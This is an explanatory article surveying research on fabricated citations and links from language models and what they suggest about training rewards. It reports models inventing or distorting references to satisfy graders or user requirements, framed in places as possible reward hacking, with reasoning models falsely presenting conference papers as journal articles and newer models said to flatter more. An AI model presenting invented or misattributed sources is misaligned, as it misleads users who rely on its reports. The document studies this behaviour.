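# Fabricated Citations and URLs as Evidence of What Training Rewarded

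## What is a fabricated citation, and why might it tell us about training?

A fabricated citation is a reference or link, presented as real, to a source that does not exist. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have produced such citations since their first public releases. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists some of the consequences. For example, a New York attorney was sanctioned in 2023 for a brief containing case citations that ChatGPT had made up.

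Fabricated citations may also be evidence of how developers train these models. Developers shape a model by scoring its output and strengthening whatever scores well, but they publish little about how they score. Outsiders therefore try to infer the scoring from the behaviour they can see.

### One invented reference, field by field

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for six short literature reviews on mental disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). Naddaf and Quill quote an invented reference that evidently comes from that experiment (*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026). The reference credits three psychologists with a 2022 review article on single-session interventions, treatments designed to work in one sitting, and includes a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign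 to an article.

The journal's contents page for *Volume 18, 2022* and the publication list in the first author's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) are enough to check most of the fields.

| Field | As the model gave it | What a check turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Real researchers, who published together in 2015 and 2019 |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article, though Schleider has several with similar titles |
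| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, 2022 | A real journal, and the volume fits the year |
| Pages | 351–378 | They start inside an article on recurrent depression (329–357) and stop inside one on suicide among African American adolescents (359–385) |
| DOI | Opens like the journal's other DOIs | Leads to no publication |

Almost every part of this citation matches something real. Schleider did write a review of single-session interventions for this journal, but it came out in 2025, in volume 21, with seven co-authors who include neither Abel nor Weisz. The model had made a reasonable guess at an article that could exist. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells citation-checking software, told Naddaf and Quill that he calls these "Frankenstein" citations.

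A reader checking the reference would probably click the DOI first. That works here because the DOI is dead. But Linardon and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 DOIs GPT-4o attached to fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles, so the reader also has to check that the linked article matches the reference. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the reference, then for its authors, then for its title, repeated this in other databases, and finally went through the journal's volume and issue by hand. The last step is decisive because a database may be missing a real article, while the contents of a published volume are fixed.

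### Fabricated, corrupted and unsupported citations

Two other faults resemble fabrication, but both involve a real source. A corrupted citation has incorrect details, such as the wrong author, year or identifier. An unsupported citation is attached to a claim that the source does not support.

The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a corrupted citation when Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited his work. According to Naddaf and Quill, the citation had a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper traced the citation to a suggestion from ChatGPT, and the journal later corrected it.

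Researchers must decide how many details can be wrong before a corrupted citation counts as fabricated. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) count a work as real if they can find a publication that matches or nearly matches both title and authors, so a wrong journal is only an error. Linardon and colleagues use much the same rule. The rule is sensible, but "nearly" leaves room for judgement, and any published rate of fabrication depends on how close a match the checkers required.

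Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, label each field of a citation separately. A field can be correct, partly correct, missing, substituted (the value belongs to a different real paper or to the wrong version of the right one) or fabricated (the value has no traceable source). These labels help diagnose errors, since a substituted value suggests that the model picked up the wrong record and a fabricated one suggests that it had no record.

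The three faults also take different amounts of work to catch. A reader can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up, but has to compare a corrupted one with the true record field by field, and has to read the source to catch an unsupported one.

Links fail in a simpler way than bibliographic entries. An entry has half a dozen fields that a reader can check against one another, as with the page numbers above. A web address, or URL, is one string with a predictable form: the site's name, then perhaps a section, a date and a few words from a headline. A model trained on thousands of addresses from one newspaper can produce another in the same pattern, and the link either works or doesn't. DOIs are also predictable. One fake reference in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* is to a nonexistent article, numbered j2449, in the medical journal *BMJ*. Its DOI ends in "bmj.j2449",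 which follows the journal's rule.

A dead link may of course have been alive once. Rao and colleagues therefore look up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy from any date, they call the link stale. If it holds none, they call the link hallucinated, so that

hallucinated links = non-resolving links − stale links.

The test is good but imperfect. The paper describes its rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, but one of its caveats implies they could be too high, because the test counts a real page as invented if it vanished without ever being archived. A live link also proves little, because it may lead to a page about something else. Still, the whole check takes 83 lines of Python, so a developer who wanted to penalise dead links could do so fairly easily.

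### Who scores a model, and what the grader can see

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly "tokens", which are words or pieces of words). A formula grades the model, giving a better score the more probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. The formula uses only the text, so it can't distinguish true sentences from false ones.

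Pretraining also never scores references the model writes itself, because the model is only predicting references that other people wrote. When it has to predict the end of a DOI it has not memorised, it scores best by spreading probability over plausible digits. If a user later asks for a reference, the model samples from that distribution.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers refine it in a second phase called post-training. In one standard method, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

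This process uses two graders in sequence, a human rater and then a reward model. The rater sees the prompt and the answers and could look up the references, but whether they do depends on instructions, time and pay. The Schleider reference would look real at a quick glance. The reward model normally receives only the text. It learns what the chosen answers have in common, so if raters let invented references pass, it doesn't learn to penalize them.

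Automatic scores can also overrate a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper on this method, thanks two researchers in its acknowledgements for pointing out that the automatic metrics on TruthfulQA had overstated the gains of the newly trained models. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The metrics were used to evaluate the models, not to train them, but a reward signal can overstate improvement in the same way.

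A further stage is reinforcement learning with automatic graders. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics or code, the grader is often a program that compares the answer with a key or runs a set of tests. If the program checks only the final answer, a correct answer that relies on invented sources gets full marks. For open-ended writing, the grader is often another language model with a list of criteria. Unless that model can search, it can assess a reference only by how plausible it looks and by what the model learned in its own training.

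A lenient grader is one that gives credit to plausible output without checking whether it is true. A reward model that can't look up sources has to be lenient about references, however carefully its makers built it.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer. Training usually scores the answer, so it shapes the trace only indirectly. Traces matter here because they sometimes appear to show that the model lacks a source and is about to supply one anyway, as OpenAI reported of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model.

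A model without search tools writes references from what it retained in training. A model with them can query a search engine and copy details from the pages it finds, though it may still rely on memory. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked three search-equipped models for reference entries, accuracy was much lower for very recent papers than for famous ones, which they take as a sign of heavy reliance on memory. But search engines index new papers late, so reliance on memory may not explain the whole difference. Search also lets a grader check whether the model visited a link it cited, but only if the grader receives a log of the visited pages along with the answer.

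### From the habit to the reward

Post-training strengthens whatever scored better than the alternatives the model tried, so a habit that graders reliably punished should fade. If a habit survives a lot of training, that is some evidence that graders did not reliably punish it.

How much evidence depends on a comparison, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds after seeing the habit = odds before × P(habit persists | graders let it pass) ÷ P(habit persists | graders penalised it).

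Invented references are weak evidence of lenient grading if they would have arisen and persisted under strict grading too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they persist nine times in ten under lenient grading and two times in ten under strict grading. Seeing them persist then multiplies the odds that grading was lenient by 4.5. If they are so hard to remove that they persist eight times in ten even under strict grading, the multiplier drops to about 1.1, and we learn almost nothing about the grading.

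Even where the inference holds, it is easy to claim too much, because a fabrication that training did not penalise was not necessarily rewarded. Graders usually give one score to a whole answer, so a clear and helpful answer with one invented reference may well score higher than a thin answer with none. Training then strengthens everything in the higher-scoring answer, including the invented reference. A model may also carry over a habit of confident guessing from tasks that involved no references.

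A wrong output also does not show what caused it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that, on short factual questions, an answer that doesn't match the key may be a valid one the key omits, and even a real error may not have come from random guessing. A corrupted citation could likewise come from a slip of memory, a bad database record or a guess, and the text would look the same in each case.

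There are three possible explanations for fabricated citations. The first is prediction error. A model learns the general form of references far better than it learns individual references, so it fills the gaps with likely-looking details. If this is the main cause, base models should fabricate citations even though they have had no post-training. Fabrications should be most common where there was little relevant training text, and in the parts of a reference that follow no learnable pattern, such as page ranges and the last digits of a DOI.

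The second is scoring that rewards guessing. If a grader gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a model scores better on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, combine this with the first, arguing that errors originate in pretraining and survive because most tests are marked this way. In this account the grader does check the truth, so guessing raises the score only because some guesses are right. Fabricated citations should therefore replace abstentions mainly where the model has partly memorized a source, and they should become less common once wrong answers lose points.

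The third explanation is that lenient graders give credit for invented references because they don't look them up. If so, a guess can earn credit even when it has no chance of being right. The model should then invent references even when it has nothing to go on, as long as they look credible, and should do so less often where graders do check, such as for links that a program tests.

All three explanations predict more fabricated citations on obscure subjects, where the model knows less and the grader probably does too, so counting fabrications by topic won't distinguish between them. A better test is to change the scoring while keeping the model's knowledge fixed. If fabrication came from prediction error alone, we would have no reason to expect it to change with the scoring.

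## How often do models invent references, and under what conditions?

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, for short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 18%.

*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on medical references. The models received the selection criteria of 11 published reviews on disorders of the shoulder's rotator cuff and had to list the studies that belonged in each. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that rule, GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Bard 91.4%. These rates were lower than in the 2023 test for GPT-3.5 and higher for GPT-4.

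Later studies have tested many more models on many more references, and their results are even further apart.

### Rates reported in 2026

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., February 2026) tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 by asking each for references in 40 fields of computer science. Of the 331,809 references collected, 50.3% were invalid, meaning that neither bibliographic databases nor a web search turned up a nearly identical title. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Models from the best-known companies did not all have low rates. Claude Sonnet 4's was 21.84%, GPT-5's was 50.92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 59.47%.

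A second audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models. The references covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language-related AI. The main prompt asked for at least eight papers and told the model to cite only papers it was confident exist. The reported fabrication rates still ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

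Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin added a set of 74,196 references from nine models in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations* (May 2026). They distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. As these terms are usually used, intrinsic hallucinations contradict a source, while extrinsic ones have no source that could confirm them.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports the widest range of fabrication rates, from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five tested models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and only 31.8% were correct in every field. The remaining third would include refusals and corrupted citations.

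### Why the same model gets different rates

Only part of the spread reflects real differences between models. The first two audits tested two of the same models and got different results for them.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, strict threshold | Naser, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

Llama invents references three times as often as DeepSeek in the first column, but slightly less often in the last. The prompts and subjects differed between the audits, but the last two columns cover the same references, so only a difference in definition can explain the gap between those two columns.

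Naser gives each reference a score out of 100 by comparing it with the closest record in three databases:

score = 60 × title overlap + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

Title overlap is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose a model cites a real paper with a ten-word title but drops one word from the title, names the right authors and gives the wrong year. The title overlap is 9/10, so the reference scores 54 for the title, 20 for the authors and 0 for the year, a total of 74. It counts as hallucinated under the strict threshold of 80 but as real under the loose threshold of 65.

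Now take 100 references from GPT-4o-mini, in the proportions that the audit gives for that model.

| Score | References | Strict verdict | Loose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 55 | real | real |
| 65 to 79 | 28 | invented | real |
| below 65 | 17 | invented | invented |
| **Rate of invention** | | **45%** | **17%** |

The loose figure is probably closer to the truth here. Naser had a model with web search look for 75 references from each band, and it found all 75 from the top band, 71 from the middle and 8 from the bottom. Nearly all the middle-band references were therefore corrupted citations of real papers, with some details wrong, rather than fabrications. If those samples are representative, about 17% of the 69,557 references were fabricated, compared with 41.7% under the strict threshold.

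The middle band looks much worse in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026), which uses a similar formula but puts doubtful references in a separate "unresolved" class. A hand check of 35 of these found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. The study's formula compares titles more loosely, so an invented title made of common words may score fairly well. A threshold that works in one study may therefore not work in another.

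Gaps in the databases cause false alarms as well. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the model references they had flagged and found 8 mistakes, mostly sources that were not papers or that the databases indexed poorly. The same software did far worse on the reference lists of published papers, where 1,301 of its 2,530 flags were for real works. Published papers contain so few invented references that a checker's errors can outnumber them. The same will happen in tests of language models as the models improve, and a measured rate of 1% or 2% may consist largely of false alarms.

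One way around this is to ask questions that have no correct citation, so any citation in the answer must be fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, does this and also asks for real but rarely cited papers.

Rates also depend on whether a model may decline, and on how the researchers count it when it does:

fabrications per request = share of requests answered × share of answers fabricated.

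In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate per request, but it answered only about half the time. If 10.2% of its responses were fabrications, roughly one in five of the references it supplied did not exist. Only two of the 26 models declined any requests. Xu and colleagues ruled out abstention by using a prompt that demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list. A model that could recall only six suitable papers but had to supply ten could only invent the rest, repeat some or disobey the prompt. Fabrication rates from such a prompt are much better evidence of how well models recall real references than of whether they would have abstained if allowed.

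Any average also depends on the choice of models. Naser left out the largest systems and those that specialise in reasoning. Within model families, the larger version had a lower rate: 11.4% for GPT-5-mini against 23.3% for GPT-5-nano, and 33.5% for Llama 4 Maverick against 49.4% for Llama 4 Scout. Newer versions did not always do better. OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while Anthropic's worsened from 48.8% (Claude Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). Under the loose threshold, both changes are smaller but go in the same direction. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have changed the training data or not tested for citation accuracy, but has no evidence to decide between these explanations.

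### Requests that raise or lower the rate

Models invent more references on obscure subjects, as all three explanations predict. In Linardon and colleagues' 2025 experiment, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Using the strict threshold, Naser found the lowest rate in language-related AI (26.6%) and the highest in structural engineering (50.1%). In Xu and colleagues' data, average rates ran from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. DeepSeek, the best model, varied just as much, with rates of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the leftover category "other computer science".

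Models also do worse when asked for recent work. When Naser asked for seminal papers, 55.0% of the references failed the strict check. When asked for advances from 2020 to 2025, all ten models had higher failure rates, and 74.1% of the references failed. Both figures are well above the audit's overall 41.7%, which evidently includes easier material, most likely from a task in which the models picked papers from a list. If so, the overall rates understate how often these models invent references when writing from memory.

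Zhao and colleagues tested several prompts on the same 144 questions, using Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models without search. The plain prompt asked for a paragraph with five references. Other versions limited the references to a range of publication years, asked for a survey with eight references in three or four categories, told the model not to claim access to its training documents, or combined all three. The models produced 17,443 references, and under every prompt, fewer than half of each model's references were confirmed as real.

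Specifying a date range lowered the share of confirmed references more than any other single demand, from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. At most 2.6% of the references had a date outside the range, so the models nearly always followed the rule, but often with papers that did not exist. Since every range ended in 2025 and most covered only a few years, the experiment can't separate the effect of a strict rule from that of asking for recent papers. Including a range such as 1995 to 2000 would have helped separate the two.

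Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references, while looser prompts more often led to claims with no support at all. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a model that must cite a source for a doubtful claim may have to invent the source as well.

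Asking for more references has no consistent effect on how often models invent them. Xu and colleagues requested 10, 20 or 30 references and saw no steady change in the fabrication rate. In Zhao and colleagues' survey condition, which raised the number from five to eight, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that were confirmed rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, while the share for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. One possible reason is that Claude could recall more real papers. But the survey prompt also changed the structure of the task, and neither study compared requests for one reference with requests for ten.

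Xu and colleagues also found little average change when they turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning together. The average fabrication rate went from 52.65% to 54.78%, and ten of the 13 models moved by less than four points. ByteDance's Seed model got worse by 18.7 points and GPT-5 by 16.4, while Baidu's ERNIE improved by 7.7. The test leaves open whether search helps, because the researchers controlled the settings through an outside service and warn that this may not have activated the companies' full search tools. They also changed both settings at once, so a benefit from one could have hidden harm from the other.

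By contrast, models almost never invent references when they are given a list of real papers to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, an August 2026 study, models picked about ten papers from a list in the prompt, and no model cited anything outside the list more than 1.2% of the time in the first round. Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst performer in Naser's audit, did so only 0.36% of the time, so it can copy references accurately but has trouble producing them from memory.

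Naser concludes more broadly that prompts induce fabrication and that it is not a tendency of the models themselves. The evidence is a control test in which ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses, but the test's instructions told them not to cite anything. The result shows that the models followed the instruction. It does not show how often they would cite references, or invent them, if the prompt didn't mention references.

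Invented references also change from one attempt to the next. When a model gave the same reference in at least two of three runs, Naser could match it to a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared in only one run. We would expect this if a model recalls real papers from a stable memory and makes up the others afresh each time.

### Reasoning models and a rule they could not easily meet

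Asking for a particular kind of source can also lead a model to misdescribe a real paper. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten "famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on each of 25 computer science topics. Niimi deliberately chose topics that made this hard, because researchers in these areas publish most of their best-known work at conferences. The prompt required every field, including volume and page numbers, and allowed no explanation, leaving no room for a note that the model had run out of journal articles.

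Each model did the task with reasoning on and with it off, or as low as the system allowed for Gemini. That gave 250 references per setting. Twenty students searched Google Scholar for every title, and Niimi checked the results. The last row below is what remains after subtracting the three kinds of error.

| Outcome | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
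|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely given as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| No such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real journal article, perhaps with minor errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the rule and cited conference papers, often accurately. With reasoning, they broke the rule much less often but falsified more citations. One reasoning model cited Autoformer, a well-known forecasting paper from the NeurIPS conference, as an article in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and gave a volume, issue and page numbers. Niimi calls this a distortion, which is a corrupted citation in the terms used above. The rise in distortions is statistically significant for both models.

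With reasoning on, Gemini's outright fabrications doubled from 15 references to 30. GPT-5.2's rose from 20 to 27, which could easily be chance. Of these 57 fabrications, 25 were supposed survey articles. Titles like "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook" can be written for almost any topic, and a broad journal such as *IEEE Access*, which the model cited for that one, could plausibly have published it.

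The last row of the table suggests that reasoning mostly helped the models do what the user had asked, though some falsification came with it. Niimi's reading is harsher: the models traded truthfulness for compliance. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's open violations fell by about 62 percentage points, while real journal articles rose by about 53 points and distortions and inventions by nine. Gemini's open violations fell by 40 points, and its real journal articles rose by 28. When the journal rule is left out of the scoring, GPT-5.2 gave more fully accurate references with reasoning (166, against 140 without), and Gemini gave fewer (123, against 158).

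Still, the distortions made a paper look like what the user wanted, whereas an ordinary memory error could change a venue in any way. That would fit a model whose training had rewarded it for meeting stated requirements, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because it varied how much the model reasoned and not how it was trained. Niimi also infers from Autoformer's many citations that the models must have known where it appeared. Asking the same models for the paper without the journal rule would have tested this inference, and analysing their reasoning traces, which Niimi did not do, might have tested it too.

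### Dead and invented links from systems that search

For models that search the web, the usual test is whether a link works. In April 2026 Rao and colleagues published results for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, based on 23,269 links in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links did not work, and 3.0% to 13.3% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed. The table shows six of the ten systems.

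| System | Links | Dead, never archived (probably invented) | Dead, but archived (once real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

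The two columns point to different faults, though a user who clicks a dead link can't tell them apart. A link that once worked suggests that the system found a real page, or a search index that still listed it. About two thirds of OpenAI deep research's dead links had once worked, but the archive had no copy of any of the dead pages linked by four other OpenAI systems, including the two in the table. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these systems wrote addresses without relying on search results. A technical quirk might have the same effect, for example if a system added a tracking tag to its links and the archive did not recognise the longer address.

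Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search systems do (10.7% against 4.8%). But that comparison depends on one product, Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the ordinary systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may be restricted to citing addresses it has visited, though they could not inspect it.

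In a second test, the researchers put 2,177 expert questions to three models with search and collected 168,021 links. The share that did not work, whether invented or dead, was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates again varied by subject, with Claude's at 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. They can also depend heavily on how links are checked. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which blocks automated checks. The researchers counted those links as working after testing some by hand; counting them as broken would have raised GPT-5.1's rate to 26.7%.

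Models can remove most dead links if they can check them. Rao and colleagues gave three models their link checker and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. The small model GPT-5-nano did less well. It kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, sometimes through 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead.

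Search also helps with bibliographic details, but less reliably. In April 2026 Rao and Callison-Burch gave search-equipped GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of fields and fabricated 1.8%. They fabricated page numbers most often, at 4.5%. Accuracy per field was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for very recent ones. Every request named a real paper, so these figures measure how often models make errors in references to real papers, not how often they invent references.

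The main problem with deep research agents' citations may now be that the cited pages don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages. The models did worst at citing pages that supported their claims, and they got worse at this as they searched more.

### Measurements from late 2026

The lowest rates for writing from memory come from a November 2026 test of Thai law. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models legal questions and checked every section they cited against a collection of Thai statutes. Without search, only 0.2% of the citations by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra were to laws or sections that don't exist. The 33 models invented 19,815 citations in total. In 16,209 of these, the law itself was invented, and most of those came from two small models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano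 Omni.

Legal citations are easier to get past such a check than journal references. Sections are numbered in order, so if a model names a real statute with 300 sections, any number up to 300 will pass, even if the section has nothing to do with the question. A guessed article title is unlikely to match a real one. The 0.2% is good evidence that the strongest models now rarely make up a statute, but we can't assume they do as well with obscure journal articles.

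In *NitiBench+*, the 13 proprietary models and two open DeepSeek models invented almost no references when they had a search tool. Several small models still invented them at high rates, including 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, but these models seldom or never used the tool.

Also in November 2026, the Russian magazine *TechInsider* described a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses change over time. Vladimir Gubailovsky writes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") that the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* more cautiously says that newer models invent references less often but still do so.

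The 35.3% in September's biomedical test may not contradict the more optimistic account, because the two may describe different models. That figure combines results from five models from 2026, and the strongest model named in that study, Claude Opus 4.8, is older than the Opus 5.5 that did well on Thai law. The tasks also differ. A direct comparison would require asking the newest models to write journal references on obscure subjects from memory, with permission to decline.

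## Would models invent references even if nothing rewarded it?

One way to find out is to test base models, which have had no post-training. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked each of nine open models for 12,000 computer science references from memory and checked every field. The nine included the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. With 15 references per request, the base version got 32.5% of titles and 10.3% of authors right, compared with 34.4% and 9.1% for the tuned version.

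The base model did invent references, about as often as the tuned one. But both had to fill in a fixed form, so the comparison doesn't show which would have declined if it could. Other kinds of post-training made more difference. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got only 10.9% of titles right, compared with 29.1% for the ordinary tuned version.

### Why pretraining produces errors

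In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining should lead to errors even if the training text contains none. To write only valid text, a model has to avoid all invalid text, which requires at least enough information to tell the two apart. Where it lacks that information, it will make errors.

They make this precise with a test they call Is-It-Valid. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Half of the test items come from the training text, which is all valid by assumption, and the other half are errors picked at random. The language model serves as the judge: an item passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model,

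err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is usually tiny.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the texts it rates above 1/|E| and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

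The judge can fail by accepting an error, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes an accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The judge can also wrongly reject valid texts that the model rates low. Suppose these make up 20% of the training distribution and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model must also put 20% of its own probability on low-rated texts. Few of those texts can be valid, and each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 20% goes to errors.

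For example, if the question is a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of the test items will then give a wrong birthday at least 19.5% − δ of the time.

### Papers mentioned only once

The theorem matters most for facts that follow no pattern, because nothing the model learns from other cases helps it judge them. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these arbitrary facts and prove an earlier version of the result for them. Kalai and colleagues extend it to models that answer questions and may abstain. With at least 99% probability,

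err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of those examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of the form "this paper starts on page so-and-so", with 1,000 possible pages. Twenty million papers get one statement each. The other 80 million statements cover 4 million better-known papers, at an average of 20 each. The singleton rate is 20%, and the bound becomes

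err ≥ 20% − 0.2% − 1.5% − δ = 18.3% − δ.

No calibrated model can do much better than this, however it works. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, or 20.1% here, so the lower bound could not be raised much.

We can estimate the error rate from the papers seen once, even though a model could memorise all of them and the errors fall on papers it has never seen. If we removed a random statement from the corpus, there would be a 20% chance that it was the only one about its paper. By the same reasoning, a new statement has about a 20% chance of being about a paper that the corpus doesn't mention, and the model can only guess that paper's page. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

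In this example, 83% of the papers in the corpus appear only once, but the bound is below 20% because the theorem assumes that people ask about each paper as often as it appears in the training data. Someone who mostly asks about obscure papers should expect more errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using very simple language models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts mentioned once went from 0% to 100%, the rate of invention rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the rate of invention to be lower than the share of facts mentioned once because miscalibration also rose. They also deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the rate of invention.

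### What the theorem leaves open

Calibration is the assumption that matters most. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a single factor would improve its pretraining score, so pretraining tends to push the calibration error δ towards zero. But this argument is about base models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. If δ is large, the bound may fall to zero.

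A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and abstains on everything else. Both are badly calibrated, because abstentions are far more common in their answers than in the training text, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

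Another assumption is that the model can't reliably distinguish facts from falsehoods outside its training text. *Innovation*, a 2026 theory paper, describes this as one of the regularity conditions in Kalai and Vempala's framework. The assumption fits some parts of a reference better than others. A journal's volume number follows from the year, so a model can work out the volume for a paper it has never seen, but not the page number.

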